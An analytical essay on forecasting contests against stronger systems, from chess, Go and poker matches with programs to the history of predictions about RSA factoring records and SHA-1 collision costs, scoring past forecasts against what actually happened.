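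According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the 1997 rematch. He had dominated the end of the 1996 match, just beaten several of his closest rivals at a tournament in Linares, and reached a record rating of 2820. The computer scientist Robert Levinson told his university, UC Santa Cruz, that he was confident Kasparov would win, although he knew that the new machine was faster and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had helped improve it.

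Most of this evidence concerned Kasparov or the old machine. IBM had prepared in secret, and outsiders knew little except that it had remade the chess chips and hired Benjamin. When Kasparov won the first game, almost everyone seemed to predict that he would win the match easily. Benjamin, who had tested Deep Blue for months, was convinced that it could play much better. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov prepared badly because he refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs.

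The result doesn't prove that the experts misjudged the two sides. Suppose Kasparov had a 50% chance of winning each game, a 33% chance of drawing and a 17% chance of losing, which gives the four points the experts expected. He would still have lost the match about one time in eleven. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing just after the match, believed he had played the better chess but failed to use his chances.

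### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Fan and the referee, Toby Manning, both recalled in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that they had expected Fan to win. The article also collected forecasts for AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol the following March. Other forecasts come from CTV News, Kierulf's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, the Korea scholar Hyung-Gu Lynn, and *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a blog post written after the match.

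| Forecaster | Forecast made before game 1 |
|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | 5–0 or 4–1 to himself |
| Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 5–0 or 4–1 to Lee |
| Lee Changho, professional | Lee wins "this time" |
| Kang Dongyoon, professional | Lee wins, after losing some games |
| Anders Kierulf, Go programmer | Lee wins, after losing a game or two |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, computer scientist | Lee wins; AlphaGo might be ready in a year or two |
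| Hajin Lee, International Go Federation | 50% for each side |
| David Silver, DeepMind | "anything is possible" |

AlphaGo won 4–1. Only Hajin Lee gave a probability for the match, and her 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25.

Luck is a much weaker explanation here than it was in 1997. A player who expects to win 5–0 or 4–1 must think he will win about nine games in ten. If he is right, he will win fewer than two games in only about one of every 2,200 five-game matches. If the two sides are equal, AlphaGo will win at least four of the five games 19% of the time.

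Amateurs expected much the same as the professionals. In a Go forum poll discussed in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016), 80 of 113 votes (71%) were for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". But the poll shows 12 votes for the correct score, and Uberdude congratulated only seven people after the match. Unless he miscounted, five of those votes probably arrived late. Removing them raises Lee's share to 74%. According to the blog post, Lee had 75–85% of the vote in nearly all the polls on the eve of the match.

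A share of votes is not a probability, since someone who gives Lee a 55% chance votes the same way as someone who gives him 95%. If we treat the vote shares as probabilities anyway, the correct score got seven of 108 votes, or a 6% chance, which gives a log loss of 3.9 bits. Assigning equal probabilities to the six possible scores would have done better, with a log loss of 2.6 bits.

The forecast that looks best was made after AlphaGo had already won the first two games. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attracted 571 forecasters and ended with 98% for AlphaGo. The question opened on 2 February and closed on 12 March, three hours before the third game. Lee then needed three wins in a row, and a 2% chance of that implies about a 27% chance in each game. The crowd had therefore decided by then that AlphaGo was the stronger player, but the final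 forecast doesn't show what they thought before the first game.

Ke Jie changed his mind less. According to Lynn, he still gave himself a 60–70% chance against AlphaGo after seeing Lee lose twice. He lost all three games against a newer version in May 2017.

### Judging a program by its old games

Lee and most of the other forecasters judged AlphaGo by the games it had played in October. Lee told CTV News that the program had been a few levels below him then and had not had enough time to improve. He was probably right about the October version, which Kierulf also concluded was weaker than Lee after studying professional reviews of those games.

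Professionals had found real faults in AlphaGo's play. Myungwan Kim thought it made amateur mistakes when distant parts of the board affected each other. The Go programmer Rémi Coulom explained this by saying that its neural network could not carry information further than 13 points across a board 19 points wide. Like Hyatt's worry about passed pawns in chess, this pointed to a weakness but not to how many games AlphaGo would lose because of it, or whether it would still matter in March.

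Kierulf came closest to allowing for the delay. He listed ways DeepMind could improve the program in five months, such as using more training positions and more computing power, and expected it to be significantly stronger in March. He also noticed that Google had chosen both the opponent and the date, which suggested it was confident, but he still bet on Lee.

Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, thought Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level, but said that nobody knew how much it had improved. A forecast for the match has to average over the possible levels of improvement. Suppose someone gives Lee a 95% chance against an unchanged program and a 20% chance against a greatly improved one, and thinks both equally likely. Lee's overall chance is then 57.5%, far below what a forecast of 5–0 implies.

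Even a little information about the new version made Lee less confident. On the eve of the match he heard DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, explain how the program worked. The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* reports that Lee then doubted his forecast of 5–0 or 4–1, though he still expected to win. DeepMind knew more than Lee did, but AlphaGo's record of 494 wins in 495 games against other programs could not show how it would do against someone of his strength. Hassabis said one purpose of the match was to find weaknesses his team didn't know about.

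Some of those who backed AlphaGo had little information either. Two of them explained their votes in the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, where Simba was discussing the first game. One had found that programs rarely make mistakes late in the game and expected AlphaGo to win 3–2. The other expected Lee to underestimate AlphaGo and lose every game.

The same mistake may explain the odds on Libratus, Carnegie Mellon University's poker program, which played four leading professionals in January 2017. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reports that betting sites put the odds against it at between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1, which implies a 17–20% chance of winning. *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (Darrow, 2017) gives the same odds, but the two reports may not be independent. Spice, who wrote for the university, got the odds from Tuomas Sandholm,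 one of the program's developers, and Darrow had also interviewed Sandholm. An earlier program from the university had lost to professionals in 2015, and Spice described Libratus as two generations ahead of it. Jason Les, who played in both contests, declined to guess and compared Libratus to a player who had been practising alone in Antarctica for years.

*How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reported that Libratus won by more than 1.7 million virtual dollars. A forecast that gave it a 17–20% chance of winning gets a Brier score of 0.64 to 0.69, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The organisers did more to reduce the effect of luck than those of the chess and Go matches. They scheduled 120,000 hands and dealt the cards in mirrored pairs, so that a human at one table held the cards that the program held at another.

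### What a very large rating lead means

Once a program is far stronger than its opponent, the Elo formula makes the result easy to forecast. A lead of 2,400 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about one in a million. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an experiment by a player rated about 1100 who calculated roughly those odds against the chess program Stockfish.

Nobody can directly measure an ordinary player's chance of beating one of the strongest programs, because it would take millions of games. The programs also earn their ratings mainly against each other, so few games connect them directly to ordinary players. The true chance could be one in ten thousand or one in a billion. The difference hardly matters when forecasting a single game, because a forecast using any of these figures scores almost perfectly if the program wins.

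The estimate of a machine's rating lead matters when someone uses it in further calculations. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* starts from a rating of about 3500 for AlphaZero and grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 points. On that basis, losing its queen would reduce AlphaZero to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. The Elo formula would give the grandmaster an expected score of 99.7%.

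The same conversion fails badly for the player rated 1100. If a bishop is worth about 3.5 pawns, playing without two bishops should lower Stockfish's rating by 1,400 points. Stockfish would still be 1,000 points ahead, and the player should score 0.3%. The player actually won about half the games. The experiment was small, but such a large difference is unlikely to be chance. An extra piece doesn't seem to be worth a fixed number of rating points. Its value depends on who has it, how much time they have, and how the program plays from a lost position.

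### Giving a grandmaster an extra knight

When a chess program starts without one of its pieces, the result becomes uncertain again, even though the program is known to be the stronger player. Leela, the open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has played such games on the site Lichess since 2024. Early that year its developers estimated, in *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, that a strong grandmaster with an extra knight would probably have a fair match at blitz speed, where each player has a few minutes. In March David Navara beat Leela 7–3 with an extra knight, playing mostly blitz.

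The developers then retrained the network on knight-odds games against a program that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). An ordinary chess program chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, so in a bad position it may give up a rook to avoid a checkmate that a person could easily miss. The retrained Leela looks for moves that cause people trouble.

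Kaufman, who in 1989 had missed the date of Deep Blue's victory by only two years, now runs the Leela programs on his home computers. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman 2024), he wrote that a close match was likely, based on an anonymous grandmaster's recent loss to Leela by only 4½–5½. Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. All six losses came in the ten games played at three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, and he won one and drew three of the other four. Kaufman's forecast was reasonable for the rapid games he had in mind but poor for the blitz games that made up most of the match.

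The table gives the humans' results. The figures for Navara and Liang and the terms of Benjamin's match come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported Hikaru Nakamura's loss at knight odds.

| Date | Human side | Extra material | Time for each human | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 7 of 10 |
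| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes | 4½ of 14 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes | 4½ of 8 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes | ½ of 9 |
| Spring 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2 of 16 |
| Summer 2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes | 4½ of 14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players, up to 2463 | Rook | 90 minutes | 9 of 31 |
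| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes | 20 of 34 |

Except perhaps in Nakamura's knight-odds games, the players also gained a few seconds with each move.

Top players misjudged the value of material too. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, after losing 14–2 with an extra knight, expected an extra rook to help more than it did and was surprised to lose again. A faster computer helped Leela a little in the second match. In March 2026 Leela's side gave up a queen for only a knight, which Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) calls a resignable position. Several grandmasters and international masters tried to win a $300 prize for finishing ahead over 30 games, but only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded.

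Results at one speed were a poor guide to results at another. Benjamin, the grandmaster who had helped IBM in 1997, prepared with 77 games against Leela at ten minutes a side. He won one, drew 14 and lost 62, a score of 10%. Kaufman thought that time pressure had decided many of them. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024), he expected Leela to win at rapid speed but asked "who knows?" about games lasting an hour or more. In the match, Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five, according to a post by Kaufman that Blass (2025) quotes under the same title. The extra time therefore improved Benjamin's performance by about 420 rating points, if we ignore changes to Leela's settings during the match.

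The forecast that an extra queen was enough to crush AlphaZero also looks right or wrong depending on the time limit. With an extra queen and ten minutes a side, Benjamin scored 94% against Leela. At one minute a side, players rated over 3000 on Lichess scored only 19% in 446 games. Neither result tests the forecast directly, because Leela had trained for these games and AlphaZero had not.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives enough detail to test the Elo formula. Playing without a rook, Leela had achieved a performance rating of 2909 in blitz games against leading grandmasters. If that rating had carried over to slow games, the formula would have predicted a score of 98.6% against the Jerusalem players, whose ratings averaged 2166. Leela scored 71%, a performance rating of 2321.

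A single rating didn't fit the slow games well either. At 2321, Leela should have scored about 85% against the untitled players, who averaged about 2020, but it scored 75%. Against the titled players, who averaged about 2290, it should have scored about 55% but scored 68%. The samples are small, but Leela Chess Zero reports the same pattern elsewhere. It explains that when the opening goes badly, Leela often allows a draw by repeating moves. Weaker players take the draw while stronger ones play on, so the weaker players do better than their ratings predict.

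Players can exploit this habit with a well-chosen plan. In the discussion Kaufman started about Nakamura's match, Pablo Restrepo, who specialises in playing against computers, reported 14 blitz games he had played against Leela with an extra rook. In the drawn games he posted, he blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth until Leela repeated moves. He drew five games and lost nine, scoring 2½ points. His Lichess rating was 2082, and the Elo formula gives an expected total of about a tenth of a point against an opponent performing at 2909. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, another player describes how he beat Leela with an old opening line.

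### How a weak program beat KataGo

Restrepo had an extra rook, but in Go a program and then a person beat a superhuman opponent without a handicap in their favour. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays much better than the best humans. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

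The adversary learned from its games against that copy. An ordinary Go program plans its moves as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This let it look for positions in which KataGo would reply with a mistake, so it didn't need to be as good at Go as KataGo.

The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. KataGo stopped playing when it evaluated its territory as secure, but the adversary had left stones there that counted under the strict computer rules, so KataGo lost on points. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality.

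Nobody could dismiss a later attack in that way, because it won by capturing stones. The adversary built a small group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounded the ring from the outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe and kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the stones. Losing such a large group normally decides the game.

This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced the success rate but did not stop the attack. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs can beat it.

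No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A 97% score would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, and KataGo is far above the amateurs, but the amateurs beat the adversary. Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a circle in which each player beats the next.

People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public Go server, without computer help during play. With only 15 games, the 95% interval for his success rate is wide, but its lower end is still 70%. A forecaster who knew only that a strong amateur was about to play KataGo would reasonably have expected him to lose every game.

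The forecaster would have been wrong to assume that a program's average strength predicts its results against every opponent. KataGo's rating was based on games against opponents who were trying to play good Go. Suppose a program beats all but one of a million possible strategies. It will win almost every game against opponents who choose a strategy without knowing about the exception. But an opponent who tests strategies until one works, and then repeats it, will win almost every game, even though the program's average is still accurate.

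Looking for the programs' weaknesses had not helped the champions. Lee opened the first game against AlphaGo with an unusual move, apparently to avoid positions the program had studied, and members of Simba's forum thread thought the plan had backfired. One of them quoted Kasparov, who admitted that he could not resist targeting Deep Blue's weaknesses and warned that players who try to trick a computer can end up tricking themselves.

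The champions had little chance to search for weaknesses. Lee had five games. Kasparov had six in 1997, and asked for the records of ten Deep Blue games before any further match. The adversary could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as its developers' budget allowed. The four poker professionals had 20 days to study Libratus together, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* notes that Libratus kept computing its strategy during the event. Before relying on a rating, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the opponent can practise against the same version that will play.

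KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. The new version could deal with the original adversary, which might have led a forecaster to expect that the problem was over. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each one:

| Defence | Wins for the new adversary |
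|---|---|
| Training on positions built to contain the flaw | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The vision transformer can connect distant parts of the board directly, so it lacks the limit that Coulom identified in AlphaGo. It still lost to an attack on a ring of stones, and most of the reliable attacks on the other defended versions also targeted a ring. In each case, the program's good record against the old adversary was little help in predicting how it would do against a new one trained to beat it.

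## Forecasting when codes would be broken: factoring and hash functions

RSA is a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures. Its public key includes a number that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but recovering them from a product of several hundred digits takes so much work that the key stays safe until someone finds a faster method or builds a much more powerful machine.

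Anyone who chooses the length of an RSA key is forecasting what attackers will be able to do during the key's lifetime, with whatever mathematics and computers they have. Those future attackers are the stronger system in this case. As in chess, the forecaster can't know the opponent's moves in advance, but can still estimate how fast methods and computers will improve.

### The message that nobody would ever read

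In Scientific American in August 1977, RSA's inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, offered $100 to the first person to read a message they had encrypted with a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129. They felt sure that the message would "never be recovered". Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best method known. He assumed a machine that could do a modular multiplication (multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third) in one nanosecond.

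*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes how they recovered the encrypted message, which is also the paper's title. They found the two primes on 2 April 1994, twelve years and a day after the prize had officially expired.

Atkins and colleagues also tried to reconstruct Rivest's figure, because he couldn't remember how he had obtained it. At a billion multiplications a second, 40 quadrillion years allows 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 was probably Pollard's rho method, which takes about 2√p steps to find a prime *p*, with two multiplications per step. For a 63-digit prime, that comes to at most 1.3 × 10^32 multiplications, a tenth of the number Rivest's figure allows. They suggest that he miscounted a zero and should have said 4 quadrillion years.

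That slip made little difference. The larger problem was that Rivest had estimated how hard factoring was with the methods of 1977, and the inventors treated his estimate as a forecast that covered all later methods. The table shows how long other methods would take on his imagined machine.

| Method | Time on Rivest's imagined machine |
|---|---|
| Pollard's rho, with the zero corrected | 4 quadrillion years |
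| Linear sieve, by the formula of 1978 | About 11 years |
| Elliptic curve method | About 2 months |
| Quadratic sieve, as used in 1994 | Less than a day |

The top two rows are for a 125-digit number and the others are for RSA-129. The 11 years come from the formula

L(n) = exp(√(ln n × ln ln n))

with one operation per nanosecond. This is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out terms that Atkins and colleagues warn are not negligible. But the inventors used it themselves in their 1978 paper on RSA, so within about a year of the challenge they had published a method that cut trillions of years to something like a decade.

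Better methods therefore cut the work by a factor of more than 10^18. Machines contributed much less. The factorisation took 4,000 to 6,000 *mips-years*. One mips-year is a year's work by a computer that executes a million instructions a second, about the speed of a VAX 11/780 from the late 1970s, so one VAX would have needed roughly 5,000 years. About 600 volunteers lent idle time on more than 1,600 machines and finished the main stage in under 220 days, about 8,000 times faster. By the rough conversion of Atkins and colleagues, Rivest had imagined a single machine several hundred times faster than this whole network, but he had not allowed for future advances in mathematics.

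### Guy's surprise and Schneier's tables

In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers of about 10^80 "without special form" before the end of the century. *Factoring*, a newsgroup post by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1995), lists records of 80 digits in 1985, 90 in 1988 and 100 in 1989. The word "regularly" makes the exact date of Guy's error debatable, but his forecast had already failed about ten years before its deadline.

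Schneier recalls that specialists were also too pessimistic about a newer factoring method, the general number field sieve. In 1989 mathematicians would have said it would never be practical. In 1992 they would have said it was faster than the quadratic sieve only for numbers above 130 to 150 digits, but by 1995 it was faster for numbers well below 116 digits. This is weak evidence because he names no forecasters.

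Schneier concluded from this history that "making predictions is foolish", but he still made several. He estimated that factoring a 768-bit number (232 digits) would take 200 million mips-years with the number field sieve as it stood. It would take 100,000 mips-years if mathematicians could make the sieve as fast on general numbers as a related method already was on numbers of a special form. He assumed this speedup when he recommended key lengths.

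A team led by Thorsten Kleinjung factored such a number, RSA-768, in December 2009. According to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, the work was equivalent to 2,000 years on a single 2.2-gigahertz core. If such a core executes about one instruction per cycle, that is 4.4 million mips-years, or about 1/45 of Schneier's first figure and 44 times his second. The conversion is crude, because memory speed matters as much as processor speed in factoring, but it suggests that the estimate assuming no progress in mathematics and the one assuming the greatest plausible progress were off by about the same factor.

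### Why nobody factored 1024 bits on time

After RSA-129, forecasters started overestimating progress instead of underestimating it. Schneier observed that "in every decade we can factor numbers twice as long", and extended this to 2045. His table of predictions starts at 1024 bits in 1995, when the record was 426, so it seems to include a safety margin. Even without the margin, his doubling rule implies a record of about 850 bits in 2004, which nobody reached until 2026.

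In 2000 the mathematician Richard Brent published a more careful extrapolation. He found that the cube root of the number of digits, *D*, in the record factorisation had grown steadily with the year. Theory predicts roughly this if computing power grows at a constant rate. His line was

year = 1928.6 + 13.24 × D^(1/3)

A 1024-bit number has 309 digits, whose cube root is 6.76, so the line reaches it in 2018.

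Schneier also printed a table that Rivest made in 1990, and called it "much too optimistic" about how long keys would stay safe. Rivest's middle estimate assumed an attacker with $25 million and the number field sieve. The next table compares these forecasts with the longest general number publicly factored by the end of each year. All figures are in bits, and the last two columns are calculated from Brent's line and from doubling the 1994 record every ten years.

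| Year | Record | Rivest, 1990 | Brent, 2000 | Doubling from 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 512 | 572 | 520 | 650 |
| 2005 | 663 | 602 | 640 | 910 |
| 2010 | 768 | 631 | 770 | 1,290 |
| 2015 | 768 | 661 | 920 | 1,830 |
| 2020 | 829 | 677 | 1,090 | 2,580 |

Brent's line was almost perfect for ten years, so in 2010 it would have been the obvious choice for anyone judging methods by their record. Over the next ten years it overshot by more than 250 bits.

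Rivest's estimates were always within about 18% of the record in these years, but this was partly luck, because he overestimated what attackers would spend and underestimated how much their mathematics would improve, and the two errors partly cancelled. Nobody is known to have spent $25 million on factoring one number, and someone who had would probably have gone well past 829 bits. Every record falls between his low and high estimates, but for 2020 these run from 489 to 2,017 bits, which is too wide a range to help anyone choose a key.

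The specialists who set the records also expected faster progress. In May 2007 Arjen Lenstra, a member of the team that had solved RSA-129, helped factor a 307-digit number of a special form. Asked whether the writing was on the wall for 1024-bit encryption, he answered with "an unqualified yes" (Schneier 2007, *307-Digit Number Factored*). Lenstra declined to give a date, but noted that the previous step from special to general numbers of the same size had taken nine years. At that pace, a general number of 307 digits would have been factored in 2016.

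That lag has more than doubled. A Japanese team factored a special number of 274 digits in January 2006, according to *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept by the French computing laboratory LORIA. Twenty years later, nobody had publicly factored a general number that long.

Kleinjung's team estimated that a 1024-bit number would be about 1,000 times harder to factor than RSA-768, and thought it reasonable to expect academics to factor one well within the next decade. The difficulty estimate has held up. It implies about 2 million core-years, and Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) gives a recent figure of 500,000 to 1 million, presumably on faster cores. The expected date was wrong because it required available computing to double every year for ten years.

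No academic team assembled a thousand times the resources used in 2009. The next large records were RSA-240 (795 bits) in December 2019 and RSA-250 (829 bits) in February 2020. RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). That was only a third more than the 2009 record, although each core did more work and the software had improved.

The earlier growth had been exceptional. By Schneier's figures, the computation behind record factorisations rose from 0.1 mips-years in 1983 to 5,000 in 1994, a factor of 50,000. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, faster machines account for a factor of about 160. The remaining factor of about 300 came from replacing 9.5 hours on one Cray supercomputer with eight months on 1,600 machines. A project can make that change only once, so anyone who extrapolated the curve was assuming that attackers would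 keep finding many more idle computers.

Forecasters who guessed at a formula instead of following the curve could do much worse. In a comment on Schneier's 2007 post, a reader called Freddo assumed that each extra bit made factoring 10% harder, and calculated that a cluster of eighty 2.2-gigahertz computers would need 33,000 years to factor a 768-bit number. Less than three years later, Kleinjung's team factored one with work that would have taken eighty cores of that speed 25 years.

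The 829-bit record lasted until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he ran the number field sieve on graphics processors and that AI agents helped write and tune the code. The main computation took about two weeks and would have cost about $414,000 at the prices he used. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that in the same month an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge in about ten days, on thousands of chips.

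A 1024-bit number is about 80 times harder to factor than RSA-260, according to the standard running-time formula for the number field sieve. At Lu's prices, factoring one would cost about $30 million if the computation ran equally efficiently at that size. The date of the first public factorization now depends largely on whether someone wants to spend that much and announce the result, much as the date of Deep Blue's victory depended on IBM's budget. A government might have reason to pay for the computation and keep the result secret.

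### The price of a SHA-1 collision

A cost forecast avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on who decides to pay. In 2012 Jesse Walker, a researcher at Intel, made one for SHA-1, then a standard *hash function*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature usually covers the fingerprint, not the whole file. Someone who can produce a *collision*, two files with the same fingerprint, may be able to get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one.

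Schneier published Walker's calculation of the cost of a SHA-1 collision in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, and many later reports credit Schneier with it. Walker started from an attack that the researcher Marc Stevens had designed but nobody had carried out, which needed about 2^60 SHA-1 operations. At 2^14 processor cycles each, that is 2^74 cycles. A server with 32 cores performs about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack needed 2^13, or 8,192, server-years. Renting a server at 4 cents an hour costs about $340 a year, for a total of $2.77 million.

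Walker then assumed that the cost of computing would fall by three quarters every three years. Abalea (2016), in *Posted on behalf of customer*, reports his figures as $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 below are interpolated at the same rate.

| Date | Walker's forecast | Later figure | Forecast ÷ later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–120,000, estimated | 6 to 9 |
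| February 2017 | About $275,000 | About $100,000, first collision | Nearly 3 |
| January 2020 | About $70,000 | $11,000, estimated | 6 |

The 2015 figure comes from a research paper quoted in Security Affairs' *Cost of Breaking SHA-1 decreases due to a new Collision Attack* (2015). Methics' *SHA-1 Hash Collision Demonstrated* reports that the 2017 collision confirmed that estimate, and Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020) gives the figure for 2020. The 2020 researchers also put the cost of a *chosen-prefix* collision, in which the attacker starts from two different documents of their choice, at $45,000. That attack is harder than a simple collision and more useful to a forger, but it still cost less than Walker had forecast for a simple collision.

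Walker's cost estimates were always too high, but prices were falling so fast that his estimates were off by only two to four years. His projected cost falls to $100,000 in 2019 and $11,000 in 2024.

Most of the error in 2015 arose because Walker had priced ordinary processors, and graphics cards turned out to be much faster for this attack. According to Infowarrior's *SHA1 crypto algorithm underpinning Internet security could fall by 2018*, he had warned that he was leaving graphics processors out, and that replacing SHA-1 was therefore probably more urgent than his figures indicated. He didn't estimate how much the omission mattered. He also expected a university research project to be able to afford the attack by 2021, and researchers carried it out in 2017 with sponsored computers.

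The three rows are not three independent tests. They all check one forecast of one function, and the same omission affects all of them.

A forecast based on the nearest precedent would have erred in the other direction, putting the full SHA-1 collision years too late. In October 2015, researchers announced a *freestart* collision for SHA-1, a weaker result in which the attacker may also choose the function's starting values. Jovanovic (2015), in *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY*, pointed out that for an older function, MD5, full collisions had come eight years after the freestart kind. He added that nobody had known how to construct a full MD5 collision during those years, while Stevens had already described how to do it for SHA-1, and that the delay was hard to predict. The full SHA-1 collision came 16 months after the freestart collision.

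### Scaling up from the last attack

The most accurate forecasts in this field came from measuring an attack that had just succeeded and calculating how much work a slightly larger one would take with the same method. From a 116-digit factorisation that took about 400 mips-years, researchers estimated that a 120-digit number would take 950, and it took 825. Atkins and colleagues found that scaling up from the 120-digit number gave 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129, at the low end of the 4,000 to 6,000 it took. The 2015 estimate for SHA-1, made after the freestart attack, also proved about right 16 months later.

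The same method failed for RSA-240. According to *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*, better algorithms let the team finish with much less computing than earlier records had implied. The method still has the best record here, but that record is only three successes and one failure. It forecasts the computing needed a few years ahead at most, so it is little help to someone who needs a key to last for twenty years.

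Extrapolation can also go wrong within a single project. The volunteers working on RSA-129 had to collect millions of numerical relations, which become useful when they combine into cycles. The organisers predicted when they would finish by fitting a quadratic curve to the number of cycles so far. In December 1993 they estimated from the curve that they would need more than 13 million relations. In January they noticed that the number of cycles was growing faster than any quadratic, and they finished in March with 8.4 million relations. Although they were experts with daily data on their own computation, they had overestimated the total by more than 50% three months before the end.

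### Breaks that came without a trend

Forecasters had no such trend to extrapolate for SIKE, a method for exchanging keys that was meant to resist quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in 2017 to a competition run by the US standards institute NIST to choose new encryption standards. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves, and specialists examined it for years without finding a serious weakness. In July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round of evaluation. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

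One of the attack's main ingredients was a theorem published in 1997, before SIKE existed. Longer keys would not have helped, because the attack also broke the larger versions within a day. The best public attack had gone from infeasible to easy in one step, so a chart of earlier attacks would have shown no sign of the break beforehand.

A forecaster can't predict when such a break will happen but can allow for it. If a new scheme had a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year, it would have a 46% chance of collapsing within twenty years. The annual chance is hard to estimate because it has to come from the fate of other schemes, which differ in age, in mathematics and in how many people have tried to break them.

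RSA has survived far more scrutiny than SIKE had, but a new attack on it still came as a surprise in 2026. Researchers in San Diego and Nancy found a way to forge signatures for 1024-bit keys without factoring the keys. Xakep reports that they carried out the attack with about 1,380 core-years of computing, at most a few thousandths of what factoring such a key would take. The attacker first needs temporary access to a device that applies the private key to any number it receives. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* explains that most everyday uses of RSA don't allow this, though some hardware security modules do.

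The difference between factoring a key and breaking RSA matters when scoring old forecasts. For decades, "nobody will factor a 1024-bit key before 2026" and "nobody will break 1024-bit RSA before 2026" sounded like the same claim. Atkins and colleagues had noted in a footnote that decrypting a message might not require finding the primes, although nobody had published a faster way.

In November 2026, people feared a sudden break more than the evidence justified, as rumours spread that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048, the 2048-bit version in common use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring algorithm but didn't know how much to believe them. He later struck the comment out and asked people not to treat it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026).

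On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the attacks remain far beyond what any practical machine could carry out. The people passing on the rumours were right that a cryptography result was coming, but wrong about which systems it concerned and how serious it was.

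### Quantum computers that nobody has built

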